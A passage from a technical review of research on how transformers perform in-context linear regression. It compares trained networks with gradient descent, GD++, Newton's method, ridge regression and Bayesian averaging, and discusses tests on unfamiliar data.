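Ahn and colleagues defend the simplified setting by citing a finding that common optimizers behave similarly on linear transformers trained on regression and on practical language models. This finding is about training, and two networks can train similarly while computing different things. Mahankali and colleagues give a more direct argument for studying small networks. A language model must perform many tasks at once, so it may have limited capacity for each one, even if it is very large. But a single head in such a model also has to serve all those tasks, and the theorems give the best weights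 for only one task.

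## Small linear-attention models trained on regression

The proofs about training assume that the network starts from specially chosen weights or that parts of it are held at zero. Von Oswald and colleagues instead trained every weight from small random values and compared the trained network with gradient descent. Most of their networks consist only of linear attention layers, with each example's input and target in one token, as in the construction whose weights they set by hand.

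The tasks are the regressions described earlier, with ten noise-free examples in ten dimensions. The query token's last entry starts at zero. Each training step used 2,048 new tasks, and the comparisons used another 10,000 tasks.

### One layer and one gradient step

Von Oswald and colleagues compared a single trained layer with the hand-set layer, whose only free parameter is the learning rate, which they tuned on 10,000 tasks. Both layers reached a loss of about 0.20. The paper gives the input range as −1 to 1, but its reported losses and curvatures fit a range of −0.5 to 0.5. In that case, always predicting zero would give a loss of about 0.42, so both layers remove about half of the error.

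Two models can have the same loss and still make different predictions. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore also compared the models' predictions and their derivatives with respect to the query input. For a linear model, this derivative is the weight vector, so it shows which model the layer has fitted to the prompt. The two models' weight vectors pointed in almost exactly the same direction.

Von Oswald and colleagues then compared the trained weights with the construction's. A token has 11 entries, so the product of the key and query matrices and the product of the output and value matrices are each 11 × 11. Scale can be divided arbitrarily between the two products, so the researchers rescaled the trained key-query product until its diagonal averaged one and adjusted the other product to match. The result looked the same as the construction, which is why averaging the two sets of weights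 leaves the loss unchanged.

Half of those 242 entries could not have affected the loss, because the query token's last entry is zero and only the last entry of its output is used for the prediction. These 121 entries match the zeros in the construction because they started tiny and training did not make them grow. The other 121 acquired their pattern during training, which agrees with the proof by Zhang and colleagues that one layer reaches this solution from a suitable starting point.

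How closely the trained layer matches gradient descent depends on the number of training tasks. When von Oswald and colleagues reused a fixed set of 128 tasks, the two did not align. With more than about 2,000 tasks, they aligned almost perfectly. With some random seeds, the loss barely moved for a long time and then dropped suddenly. Adding a second head removed this delay.

When the inputs were larger than in training, the tuned learning rate was too high, and the losses of the trained layer, the gradient step and their average rose together. This test adds little for a single linear attention layer. The layer's prediction is a sum of products of three token entries, one each from a value, a key and a query, so two such formulas that agree throughout the training range also agree outside it.

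Applying the trained layer repeatedly is a harder test because the repeated layer uses weights that had no effect during training. After the first application, the query token's last entry is no longer zero, and any changes to the inputs carry over. Without damping, both the trained layer and gradient descent diverged, because the best learning rate for one step is too high for many. When von Oswald and colleagues multiplied every update by 0.75, both losses fell steadily and together for 50 steps. Gradient descent was slightly more robust across other damping strengths.

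### Several layers and GD++

A network that applies the same trained layer twice has a lower loss than two tuned steps of gradient descent. During training it first resembled gradient descent and then moved away from it. The difference is in the input entries. Gradient descent leaves them unchanged, but the trained layers also transform every input, including the query, according to

x ← (I − γXXᵀ)x

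Here γ is a learned number, and the columns of X are the inputs in the prompt, so XXᵀ is N times the curvature matrix. Von Oswald and colleagues named this combination of a gradient step and an input transformation GD++. A single attention head can do both if its value matrix passes on the input as well as the error.

The transformation keeps the regression problem solvable as long as I − γXXᵀ has an inverse. Any linear model of the old inputs then corresponds to a linear model of the new inputs that makes the same predictions. What changes is the curvature. A direction with curvature λ gets the new curvature

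λ(1 − γλ)²

Suppose a prompt has curvatures of 6 and 0.5, and γ is 0.1. The transformation changes the curvatures to 0.96 and 0.45, so the condition number falls from 12 to 2.1. At the best fixed learning rate, a gradient step would leave about 85% of the error without the transformation and about 36% with it. If γ were 1/6, the first curvature would become zero, and the network would lose all information about that direction.

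Von Oswald and colleagues read γ from the weights of networks trained on prompts of different lengths. The table compares γ with the largest curvature they found across 10,000 tasks.

| Examples per prompt | Largest curvature | Learned γ | Curvature that γ would erase (1/γ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.6 | 0.179 | 5.6 |
| 25 | 7.7 | 0.099 | 10.1 |
| 50 | 10.8 | 0.056 | 17.9 |
| 100 | 17.2 | 0.029 | 34.5 |

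In each case γ is small enough that no prompt loses a direction completely. This fits their explanation that training sets γ to lower the typical condition number, though their formula for the best γ gives slightly larger values. They attribute the gap to the simplicity of the formula, which uses only the extreme curvatures over all tasks.

GD++ with a fitted learning rate and γ matched the repeated layer's loss and the linear models it implied, both on inputs like those in training and on rescaled inputs. Averaging the trained weights with those of the GD++ construction still gave a working network, even when the layer was applied ten times. The evidence that these networks run an optimization algorithm is nearly as strong as it is for a single layer.

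### Five layers with separate weights

The evidence is weaker when each layer has its own weights. Matching a five-layer network involved fitting ten constants, a learning rate and a γ for each layer. The last γ has no effect because no later layer uses the inputs, so only nine constants matter. That is still very few compared with the 1,210 entries in the five layers' matrix products, and the alignment was again almost perfect.

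But the five-layer network's loss was close to zero, and any solver that accurate fits nearly the same linear model. Identifying the network's algorithm therefore requires testing it on unfamiliar inputs or examining its weights.

The match with gradient descent became worse on unfamiliar inputs for networks whose layers have separate weights, particularly far from the training range. To keep training stable in networks with more than two layers, von Oswald and colleagues also limited all token entries to between −10 and 10, and they applied the same limit to gradient descent. This limit makes the losses of both the network and gradient descent level off once inputs are large enough, so the plateau is not evidence about the algorithm.

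Averaging the weights worked only for some random seeds. One layer can change the scale of the tokens and a later layer can change it back, so rescaling each layer separately may not show that two networks compute the same thing. The failures are therefore not evidence against GD++, but the claim about deeper networks is supported by similar outputs, without the comparison of weights that made the single-layer result convincing. Von Oswald and colleagues left finding a better correction for these scale changes to future work.

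They also trained a 12-layer network with four heads per layer and feed-forward parts, and found that it closely resembled GD++. They presented their conclusion about such networks only as a hypothesis.

### Adding the parts of an ordinary transformer

To test feed-forward layers on a nonlinear problem, von Oswald and colleagues used sine waves with random amplitudes and phases. The network, a feed-forward part followed by one attention layer, saw ten points from a wave and predicted another. A second network was identical except that its attention layer was fixed to perform one gradient step. The two networks' predictions were almost the same both before and after the attention layer, so the freely trained attention weights did not do noticeably better than a gradient step. But the feed-forward part adapts to the attention layer during training, so the experiment doesn't show that the attention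 layer would take a sensible gradient step on features that developed without it.

When inputs and targets were separate tokens, a two-layer network reached the loss of one gradient step, not two, and took about ten times as long to train. Shortly before the loss fell, the first layer's output at each token became very sensitive to the next token but stayed insensitive to the others. Von Oswald and colleagues interpret this as the first layer copying each target to its input, after which the second layer performs the gradient step. The timing supports their interpretation, but sensitivity shows only that a token influences the output, not how the layer uses it. Training worked when the first layer used softmax attention but failed when it used linear attention.

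When softmax replaced linear attention in the regression step itself, a single head could not match gradient descent, and two heads removed most but not all of the difference. Both heads have unwanted off-diagonal entries in their key-query products, with nearly opposite signs, so adding the heads cancels these entries and leaves a diagonal matrix like the one in the construction. Von Oswald and colleagues derived their explanation of how a second head corrects softmax after seeing these results, so the weights are not an independent test of it.

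Normalizing the token vectors also raised the network's loss above that of gradient descent and weakened the alignment between the two. On inputs much larger than those in training, though, the normalized network did better than gradient descent, which suggests that it no longer follows the same rule there.

### Tasks with different amounts of noise

These experiments used noise-free targets, so a network could always improve by moving closer to the least-squares solution. With noisy targets, a network can move too close to that solution and fit the noise, so the best ridge penalty depends on the noise level. Vladymyrov, Sandler and colleagues (2024), in *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners*, gave each prompt its own noise level, which the network had to infer from the examples.

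Each prompt had 20 examples with ten-dimensional Gaussian inputs. The single-head networks had one to seven layers and used full matrices, diagonal matrices, or the still more restricted weights that perform GD++. The table shows how much the loss of the seven-layer networks exceeds that of ridge regression with the true noise level. It also includes three versions of ridge regression that aren't given this level.

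| Method | Noise level drawn from 0 to 5 | Noise level either 1 or 3 |
|---|---|---|
| GD++ | 0.344 | 0.222 |
| Diagonal matrices | 0.047 | 0.018 |
| Full matrices | 0.047 | 0.010 |
| Ridge regression, one penalty for all prompts | 0.365 | 0.222 |
| Ridge regression, penalty estimated from the prompt | 0.068 | 0.051 |
| The same, with two further tuned constants | 0.049 | 0.021 |

GD++ does about as well as ridge regression with a fixed penalty, and its loss stops falling after three layers. The less restricted networks match or beat ridge regression with an estimated and tuned penalty, even though only ridge regression has an exact matrix inverse available. A gradient-descent version of the method with an estimated penalty needed about 100 iterations to converge.

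A diagonal network is simple enough to write out. Let S = Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ, p = Σ yᵢxᵢ and s = Σ yᵢ², all computed from the current example tokens. Each layer then performs

x ← x + aSx + b·y·p

y ← y + c(p·x) + e·s·y

for every token (x, y), where a, b, c and e are learned numbers. GD++ is the case in which b and e are zero, with a = −γ. With a single head, ae always equals bc, so each layer has only three independent constants.

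The term with e rescales the targets. If e is negative, prompts with larger targets, which tend to be noisier, get smaller predictions. Ridge regression has a similar effect. With n examples and noise level σ, if S is close to n times the identity matrix, the ridge solution is roughly the least-squares solution multiplied by n/(n + σ²). For 20 examples, this factor is 0.95 at σ = 1 and 0.44 at σ = 5.

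The term with b changes the inputs, which affects the predictions one layer later. Vladymyrov and colleagues show that, to a first approximation, it multiplies the next gradient step by

1 + b Σ rᵢ²

where rᵢ is the error of the least-squares solution on example i. With a negative b, noisier prompts get shorter steps, which has much the same effect as stopping gradient descent early.

These corrections can be specific to the noise levels used in training. Vladymyrov and colleagues prove that two layers can be exactly right for two noise levels in very long prompts, if the inputs are scaled so that the correct factor is 1/(1 + σ²). The second layer multiplies the prediction by a factor that is linear in σ². For noise levels 1 and 3, the correct factors are 0.5 and 0.1, so the layer uses 0.55 − 0.05σ². At an unseen noise level of 2, this gives 0.35 instead of 0.2. Trained networks can have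 a similar problem. The full network had lower loss than the diagonal one at noise levels 1 and 3, but higher loss at levels absent from training.

Vladymyrov and colleagues call the learned method a new optimization algorithm with momentum. The network carries a second vector from layer to layer, much like a velocity, and each layer adds something like a gradient to it. But the network uses matrices that depend on the prompt where a momentum method uses fixed constants, and the gradient also changes the model directly. The comparison with GD++ removes b and e together, so it cannot show how much of the gain comes from rescaling and how much from shorter steps.

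They also prove that every linear-attention network of this kind keeps a linear model at every layer, whatever its weights. The query token's last entry is always −w·x for some w that depends on the examples. Finding a linear model inside such a network is therefore no evidence of gradient descent, and only the way w changes from layer to layer can identify the algorithm.

Networks with similar final losses differed in how their accuracy changed from layer to layer. With noise levels from 0 to 5, the early layers of GD++ suited noisy prompts and the later ones suited cleaner prompts, as expected when gradient descent runs for longer. The diagonal network began the same way, then improved sharply, mostly on cleaner prompts. The full network improved on clean prompts first and became less accurate on noisy ones in its last layers.

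Without noise, GD++ was not always the best method either. With two layers, its loss was 0.341, compared with 0.264 for the full network. All three versions were equally good with one layer, as the theorems predict, and by four layers all their losses were below 0.0002. The extra constants therefore matter most when the network has too few layers to finish solving the problem.

*Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms* (Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues, 2025) reports an update rule with no fitted constants, which is stronger evidence than a fitted rule because nobody could adjust it to match the network. A linear attention-only transformer was trained to fill in a missing block of a low-rank matrix, which is regression when the missing block is the query's target. The same rule appeared in the trained weights in three settings, including one that limits the rank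 of the attention and one that distributes the data. The paper proves that when all the data is visible, the rule converges at a second-order rate, like Newton's method.

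## Matching the layers of a standard transformer to solver iterations

Von Oswald and colleagues could read an algorithm from the weights of their smallest networks because those networks had so few weights. This is much harder in a standard transformer with softmax attention, feed-forward layers and several heads, so researchers have instead compared its predictions with those of known algorithms, first at the output and then layer by layer.

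### Predictions that change with depth and noise

Akyürek and colleagues trained transformers of different depths on linear regression and compared their predictions with those of several algorithms. One-layer networks came closest to a single gradient step, although the match was loose. Networks with two to four layers came closest to ridge regression, and networks with eight or more layers came closest to exact least squares. When the targets were noisy, the networks behaved like ridge regression with a penalty that increased with the noise, as the optimal penalty does.

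Shallow networks may make ridge-like predictions without solving a ridge problem, because an iterative solver that stops early makes similar errors. Ridge regression with a penalty of 0.1 recovers 91% of the hidden weight along a direction with curvature 1, and 50% along a direction with curvature 0.1. Five gradient steps with a learning rate of 0.5 recover 97% and 23%, respectively. Both methods recover less along the flatter direction, so a network with too few layers to finish an iterative method could look like ridge regression.

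Akyürek and colleagues also trained probes on the networks' activations for problems with four-dimensional inputs. The probes could recover the vector Xᵀy from about layer 7 and the fitted weight vector from about layer 12. As a control, the researchers probed a network trained with the same hidden weights in every prompt, which did not have to infer them from the examples. Probing worked less well on this network, so the probes were not simply computing the answers themselves.

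Finding Xᵀy before w fits the least-squares formula w = S⁻¹Xᵀy, but it also fits gradient descent, whose first step from zero is a multiple of Xᵀy. The encoding was nonlinear, which makes it harder to tell whether later layers use these vectors.

### Reading a prediction from every layer

Fu and colleagues studied a single network layer by layer, a GPT-2 model with 12 layers and eight heads per layer. They trained it using the set-up of Garg, Liang and colleagues, with Gaussian inputs in 20 dimensions, noise-free targets and up to 40 examples. The model had to predict each target from the examples before it.

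The network produces a prediction only after its last layer, so Fu and colleagues froze it and trained a new linear readout of the query token's vector at each earlier layer. The predictions improved with depth. From layer 3 to layer 8 the error fell at an accelerating rate, as it does in Newton's method, and then the improvement slowed. Fu and colleagues suggest that training does little to make the last layers more precise when the error is already tiny.

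They compared these predictions with each solver's in two ways. The similarity of errors is the cosine between the two methods' lists of errors on a sequence, averaged over many sequences. The similarity of induced weights is the cosine between the weights of the linear models that best describe each method's predictions. The transformer doesn't output a weight vector w, so they estimated one by having it predict many queries after the same examples and fitting a linear model to its predictions. For each layer, they found the number of solver steps that gave the highest similarity.

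The next table gives these best matches, with the similarity of errors in brackets. MesaNet uses the conjugate gradient method as its solver. The early entries for gradient descent are rough because Fu and colleagues tabulated it only at 1, 50, 100 steps and so on.

| Layer | Newton iterations | Gradient descent steps | Conjugate gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 (0.929) | 1 (0.870) | 1 (0.937) |
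| 4 | 5 (0.923) | 50 (0.831) | 2 (0.923) |
| 5 | 8 (0.927) | 50 (0.905) | 4 (0.930) |
| 6 | 10 (0.954) | 50 (0.946) | 7 (0.957) |
| 7 | 14 (0.980) | about 250 (0.974) | 12–18 (0.982) |
| 8 | 16–19 (0.988) | 400–1,000 (0.982) | 24–34 (0.990) |
| 9 | 20 (0.993) | 900 or more (0.986) | 37 or more (0.994) |

Between layers 3 and 9, each layer makes about as much progress as three Newton iterations. The number of gradient descent steps needed to match each layer grows roughly exponentially with depth, and matching layer 8 takes hundreds more steps than matching layer 7. After layer 9 the matches hardly change, because the network and the solvers have all nearly reached the least-squares solution. Fu and colleagues conclude that the network learned something like a second-order method, which uses the curvature of the loss, rather than gradient descent.

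The same pattern appeared in a network with one head per layer, and a 24-layer network also converged at an accelerating rate. Adding slight noise to the targets did not change the trend. When the targets came from small two-layer neural networks, the transformer again improved much faster than gradient descent, but its errors were much less similar to those of gradient descent than on linear tasks. With one kind of target network, the first five layers seemed only to prepare the data.

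### Ill-conditioned prompts

Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment on data with a high condition number. The inputs had a variance of 100 along ten directions and 1 along the other ten, with new random directions in every prompt. The transformer's final layers still matched 21 Newton iterations, while gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps to converge, far more than twelve layers can take at one step per layer. Fu and colleagues also note that a fixed preconditioner would not help much, because the high-variance directions change from prompt to prompt.

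The matching count of 21 is weaker evidence than it looks. On both kinds of data, the similarity to Newton's method falls after about 21 iterations, probably because of rounding errors. When a prompt has fewer than 20 examples, S has no inverse, and each Newton iteration doubles any rounding error in the directions that the examples don't cover. After 21 iterations, the error has grown by a factor of about two million, so the best match could hardly come later on either dataset.

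On the ill-conditioned data, middle layers 4 to 7 matched about 5, 9, 13 and 18 Newton iterations, so each layer corresponded to slightly more iterations than it did on the easier data. Gradient descent also needed many steps on the easier data because a prompt with 20 examples in 20 dimensions typically has a condition number in the thousands, even when the inputs have equal variance in every direction.

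### LSTMs and online gradient descent

Fu and colleagues trained a ten-layer LSTM in the same way. Its predictions did not improve with depth, and a readout after the first layer was as accurate as the whole network. Its final error was about the same as after five Newton iterations, which is far from the least-squares solution.

The LSTM's errors were most similar to those of online gradient descent, which takes one step on each new example. The version compared here sets the step size so that each update fits the newest example exactly, as the delta rule does when its step size is one and its keys have length one. The LSTM's similarity was 0.954 with online gradient descent and 0.920 with Newton's method, while the transformer's was 0.806 and 0.991.

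A memory test also distinguished the LSTM from Newton's method. After 20 examples, Fu and colleagues repeated one of them as the query. The LSTM made smaller errors on recent examples than on early ones, whereas five Newton iterations had the same average error on both. This rules out the LSTM running a few iterations of Newton's method, although their overall errors are similar. Fu and colleagues suggest that an LSTM has to learn roughly online because its memory is limited, while attention can return to every earlier example.

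### What the similarity scores can distinguish

A high similarity score is weak evidence that two methods use the same algorithm. After the first two layers, the transformer's errors had a similarity of about 0.95 with those of one gradient step, but the similarity of the induced weights was below 0.1. Two methods that both predict values near zero make nearly the same errors, because each error is then close to the negative of the target.

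The scores also do not consistently favour Newton's method. From layer 6 onwards, the induced weights were slightly closer to those of gradient descent at its best-matching step than to those of Newton's method. By the last layer, the similarity was 0.978 with gradient descent and 0.974 with Newton's method. Conjugate gradient matched the errors at least as well as Newton's method in every row of the table. The case for Newton's method therefore depends on how many steps each layer corresponds to, not on how closely they match.

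Several solvers have step counts that fit the transformer's layers. BFGS, which estimates the inverse curvature matrix from changes in the gradient, also advances by a steady number of steps per layer from about layer 6 to layer 11. Fu and colleagues therefore claim only that transformers approximately implement "some second-order method". *Re-examining learning linear functions in context* (2024) cites their paper under an earlier title, which described transformers as learning "higher-order optimization methods". The current title refers only to second-order convergence rates, which is closer to what the experiment measured.

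Two further checks are consistent with Newton's method but don't distinguish it from other methods. Networks with a hidden size of 32 or 64 could approximate least squares on the 20-dimensional problems, and smaller ones could not. The Newton construction needs a hidden size proportional to the dimension, but so does any method whose tokens must hold a 20-entry input. The induced weight vectors also lay close to the span of the inputs, meaning they were nearly weighted sums of the example inputs. Newton's method produces weights with this property, but so does gradient descent started from zero.

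The retrained readouts could account for part of the apparent speed. Each readout is linear, so it cannot invert a matrix, but it can combine partial results stored in the same vector. In the earlier example with the points (1, 2) and (2, 4), one gradient step predicts 3, two steps predict 4.5, and the right answer is 6. If the vector contained both predictions, a readout could compute 2 × 4.5 − 3 = 6. That formula is exact only for prompts with the same curvature, but training the readout on many prompts would find the combination with the lowest average error.

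The residual stream makes such combinations possible because it carries the outputs of earlier layers. The prediction from a middle layer is therefore the best that a linear readout can extract at that depth, and the next layer may not use it. Fu and colleagues' experiment cannot show whether it does.

### Three iterations per layer depends on the starting point

Three Newton iterations per layer sounds like a fact about the transformer, but it depends on how the Newton solver starts. Along a direction with curvature λ, k Newton iterations from M₀ = αS leave the fraction

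(1 − αλ²)^(2ᵏ)

of the error, while m gradient steps leave (1 − ηλ)ᵐ. For stability, α can be at most on the order of 1/λ_max² and η on the order of 1/λ_max, where λ_max is the largest curvature. With these values, k Newton iterations have dealt with the directions whose curvature is above roughly λ_max/2^(k/2), and m gradient steps with those above roughly λ_max/m. The two are therefore equally far along when

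m ≈ 2^(k/2)

By this estimate, 14 Newton iterations correspond to about 130 gradient steps and 20 iterations to about 1,000. The table lists about 250 and 900 or more, respectively, so the estimate is rough but has the right scale.

Three Newton iterations then multiply the equivalent number of gradient steps by 2^1.5, or about 2.8. If the solver had started from a multiple of the identity matrix, each iteration would have doubled that number, and the same network would have matched about one and a half iterations per layer. The steady trend with Newton's method and the exponential trend with gradient descent are also largely one finding, because a method that matches a fixed number of Newton iterations per layer must match a number of gradient steps that grows exponentially with depth.

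### Counting powers of the curvature matrix

The factor of 2.8 suggests a way to reconcile these results with those of von Oswald and colleagues. All the methods in question compute a weight vector of the form

w = (c₀I + c₁S + c₂S² + …) Xᵀy

and differ in how quickly they reach high powers of S. Fu and colleagues make this comparison for gradient descent and Newton's method. A gradient step multiplies the current w by S once, so k steps from zero reach the power k − 1. A Newton iteration multiplies the current matrix by itself, which doubles the degree. For example,

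M₁ = 2αS − α²S³

M₂ = 4αS − 6α²S³ + 4α³S⁵ − α⁴S⁷

and the highest power in Mₖ is 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1. (Fu and colleagues print different coefficients, but the powers are right.)

In GD++, the first layer also turns each input x into (I − γS)x. The second layer therefore works with the curvature matrix (I − γS)S(I − γS), which contains powers of S up to S³. It multiplies the inputs by a matrix containing S³, which raises their highest power to S⁴. Each later layer triples the highest power in the inputs and adds one, giving S¹³ and then S⁴⁰, because its update multiplies three factors that depend on the inputs by one more S. After k layers, the highest power of S in the weight vector is (3ᵏ − 3)/2.

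| Steps or layers | Gradient descent | Newton's method from αS | GD++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 15 | 12 |
| 6 | 5 | 127 | 363 |
| 12 | 11 | 8,191 | 265,719 |

The highest power a method can reach limits how much error it can remove. With a condition number of 100, 12 gradient steps leave about 18% of the error in the worst case, even with the best possible learning rate for each step. Fu and colleagues make a related argument from known lower bounds, which show that gradient-based methods cannot get much faster without second-order information. Their experiments are therefore strong evidence that the 12-layer transformer does not take one plain gradient step per layer.

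These results are not evidence against GD++. Its polynomial degree roughly triples with every layer, which leaves room for a 2.8-fold increase in equivalent gradient steps. The argument about fixed preconditioners doesn't rule it out either, because GD++ computes its correction from the inputs in the prompt. But a high degree allows fast convergence only if the learned constants are good, and constants that suit the average prompt may work poorly on unusual prompts.

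Conjugate gradient shows how much the choice of coefficients matters. It sets them separately for every prompt, and in exact arithmetic it solves a 20-dimensional problem in at most 20 steps, using no power of S above 19. The larger step counts in the table above probably reflect rounding errors. The number of conjugate gradient steps that best matched each layer roughly doubled with each layer from 3 to 7. A network could therefore follow the same path with much lower powers than Newton's method uses if it could adjust the coefficients to the prompt.

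### What remains of the dispute

Much of the disagreement concerns what counts as gradient descent. Vladymyrov and colleagues describe GD++ as a variant of gradient descent and found that such a variant can mimic Newton's method by implicitly approximating the inverse. Fu and colleagues cite this result in a footnote as support for their own claim, because the variant converges at a second-order rate. Both groups could therefore be describing the same kind of computation.

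They could also be describing different ones, because the two methods keep different quantities in the tokens. The Newton construction stores Mₖx and leaves the inputs and targets unchanged, whereas GD++ changes both. One could look for these quantities in the GPT-2 model and change them to see whether later layers respond as the algorithm implies. This would distinguish the two methods better than comparing predictions.

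Recent papers have not settled on which solver a transformer's layers match. *Transformers as Cross-Task Learners* lists both preconditioned gradient descent and Newton-type methods. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) describes the solver in most earlier work as basically gradient descent, which replaces the division in the least-squares formula with repeated multiplication and addition. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) calls the experimental evidence that training produces gradient descent "still unclear". It constructs a transformer that outputs the least-squares estimate of a simple regression problem directly, using layer normalization for the division. One of the networks trained in that paper did not appear to use layer normalization for division.

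Networks may also differ even when their average predictions match. Zhang and Cao describe a 2024 study of in-context linear regression that used adversarial attacks, small changes to a prompt chosen to make the prediction as wrong as possible. Attacks transferred poorly between transformers trained from different random seeds, and between transformers and classical algorithms. If all these systems ran nearly the same algorithm, an attack on one should usually work on the rest.

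## Trained models tested on unfamiliar data

Most comparisons between transformers and solvers used test prompts from the same distribution as the training prompts. On these prompts, a network that solves each regression problem can make the same predictions as one that has merely fitted the typical prompt. Prompts from a different distribution can distinguish the two, because a solver's formula works for any prompt, while training does not constrain a network's output on prompts unlike the ones it was trained on.

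Least squares allows an exact test. If there are enough examples to determine w, multiplying every input in the prompt, including the query, by the same invertible matrix leaves the least-squares prediction unchanged, as does the input transformation in GD++. Making the inputs ten times as large, or stretching them along one direction, therefore doesn't change the prediction. Training on a single input distribution never rewards a network for having this property.

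### Averaging over the training tasks

The main alternative to the solver reading is Bayesian. Training on squared error favours, for each prompt, the average of the possible answers, weighted by how probable each is given the examples. Suppose the training prompts use M weight vectors w₁, …, w_M equally often, and the targets have Gaussian noise of variance σ². The best prediction for a query x is then

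ŷ = Σₘ pₘ (wₘ·x), with pₘ = exp(−Eₘ/2σ²) / Σₗ exp(−Eₗ/2σ²)

where Eₘ is the summed squared error of wₘ on the prompt's examples. This predictor uses the in-context loss, but only to score a fixed list of candidates. It can compute all the scores at once, so it has no current model to improve and takes no descent steps.

For example, suppose training used only the slopes 1 and 2.5, with σ² = 0.25, and a new prompt comes from the line y = 2x. After the example (1, 2), the two slopes have weights of 0.18 and 0.82, and their weighted average is 2.23. After a second example, (2, 4), almost all the weight is on 2.5, so the average moves further from the true slope of 2. Ridge regression with a penalty of 0.25 gives a slope of 1.90 after the same two examples and approaches 2 as more arrive.

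If training instead draws a new w from a standard Gaussian for every prompt, the sum becomes an integral, and the best predictor is ridge regression with penalty σ². The Bayesian account and a ridge solver then make the same predictions. The Bayesian account specifies only the output, not how the layers compute it, so its predictions differ from a ridge solver's only if the training tasks are limited.

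### How many tasks a network needs to see

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) limited training to M tasks, each defined by a weight vector that was drawn once and reused throughout training. Every prompt had new inputs and noise. The inputs had eight dimensions, and each prompt had up to 16 examples. Their main network had eight layers and was trained on 128 million prompts for every value of M. They compared the network with the Bayesian average over the M training tasks and with ridge regression, which is optimal for new tasks from the same Gaussian.

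With up to about 64 training tasks, the network matched the Bayesian average, doing very well on those tasks and poorly on new ones. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression and did better than the Bayesian average on new tasks. Performance changed gradually, but the effect of extra training reversed between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks (16,384 and 32,768). More training moved the predictions away from ridge regression just below this threshold and closer to it above the threshold, where the network solved new tasks about as well as ridge regression does.

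It is surprising that models trained above the threshold match ridge regression, because the Bayesian average over the training tasks has a lower training loss. The title calls the result "non-Bayesian" because the models do not reach that average. Their predictions still match a Bayesian predictor, but one whose prior covers every possible w instead of the M vectors in the training set.

One explanation is that the network can't store thousands of tasks precisely and blurs them together. Raventós and colleagues tested this by replacing each stored task with a small Gaussian cloud, using the width that gave the best results on new tasks. The network still did better than this blurred average. The threshold also only roughly doubled when the number of input dimensions doubled, although the number of tasks needed to cover the space grows exponentially with dimension. Both results suggest that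 the network had learned a general method.

Below the threshold, networks tended to approach ridge regression early in training and then move towards the average over the training tasks. The number of training steps before this shift grew roughly as M^0.47, so doubling the number of tasks, M, delayed it by about 40%. Networks seem to find the general method, ridge regression, more easily than the list of tasks, which they learn only if they see each task often enough.

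Different Bayesian accounts can make the same prediction. Suppose the only example has input (1, 1) and target 1. One prior may favour splitting the weight between the two inputs, and another may favour putting it all on either one. Both give an average weight vector w of (0.5, 0.5) and predict 0 for the query (1, −1), although under the second the answer is probably near 1 or −1. In *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) therefore had a trained network extend a prompt by sampling targets for randomly drawn inputs, then fitted w to the result by least squares. Repeating this many times gives a distribution over w, which approximates the network's prior if the prompt is empty and its posterior otherwise.

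With eight training tasks, the prior recovered this way matched those tasks, and the recovered posterior on a familiar prompt matched the Bayesian average's posterior. On a prompt from a new task, the recovered posterior matched neither the Bayesian average's nor the one under the Gaussian prior. Aswadi and colleagues don't know whether the network departs from both or their method is invalid on such prompts. As M grew, the recovered posterior moved from the Bayesian average's to the Gaussian prior's, in agreement with the threshold.

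*In-Context Learning Under Regime Change* (2026) let w change partway through the sequence. A transformer with partial information about the time of the change closely tracked a Bayesian average over the candidate times. A single least-squares fit to the whole prompt would have mixed the two tasks.

### Inputs and weights from new directions

Raventós and colleagues drew their new tasks from the same Gaussian as the training tasks and did not change the inputs. Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025), in *Transformers Don’t In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, tested models on data less like the training data. They trained 12-layer transformers on prompts with 40 noise-free examples in 20 dimensions, with a new w for every prompt, and tried four kinds of shift.

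In the first, all training inputs lay in a randomly chosen ten-dimensional subspace, and the test inputs came from that subspace, the perpendicular subspace or the whole space. Least squares handles all three cases once it has enough examples. The transformer did well on the training subspace, but its error was much higher outside it. When Hill and colleagues mixed familiar and unfamiliar components, the error grew gradually with the unfamiliar share. It also differed from the error of least squares on the familiar component alone, so the network was not just ignoring the new directions.

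Restricting the weight vectors instead of the inputs gave nearly identical results. It also let the network learn from fewer examples in each prompt. When the training weight vectors lay in a subspace of 5, 10 or 15 dimensions, the error levelled off after about that many examples, whereas least squares needs 20 to determine an unrestricted w. A Bayesian predictor with a prior confined to the subspace would also need fewer examples, because it would have fewer unknowns to estimate, and it would also do badly when w lies outside that subspace. Takanami, Takahashi and Kabashima (2025), in *Learning Linear Regression with Low-Rank Tasks In-Context*, analysed linear attention trained on tasks with a shared structure of this kind and found a sharp transition in its error, governed by that structure.

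The third shift multiplied all the inputs by a factor between 0.5 and 10. The errors of least squares and ridge regression stayed nearly constant, while the transformer's grew rapidly as inputs moved further from the training scale. Some of that growth comes from the scaling itself, because a predictor with a constant percentage error has 100 times the squared error when the inputs are ten times as large. Training on scales of 1, 2 and 3 substantially reduced the problem.

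In the fourth, a network trained on noisy targets and tested on clean ones performed like ridge regression, and worse than least squares or a network trained without noise. A ridge solver with a stored penalty would do the same, so this result is only weak evidence that the network isn't a solver.

Hill and colleagues conclude that least squares, gradient descent and similar rules cannot explain how these networks generalize, and that performance depends on how closely a prompt resembles the training data. They also examined the residual stream just before the output, where the vectors for familiar prompts varied mainly along the same two directions. They used this pattern to define a normal range, which contained 94% of new prompts from the training subspace and 19% of those from the perpendicular one. The pattern is useful for detecting unfamiliar prompts, but it is weak evidence about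 the algorithm, because the last layer only has to pass on one number and a solver's final vectors could also vary along a few directions.

*The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) interprets these failures as consistent with memorization and as a counterexample to the claim that good regression results show a generalizable procedure. The counterexample is sound, but "memorization" can't mean memorizing tasks here, as it did for the networks with few tasks, because these networks saw a new w in every prompt. They learned the range of inputs and weights.

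### The gap in precision

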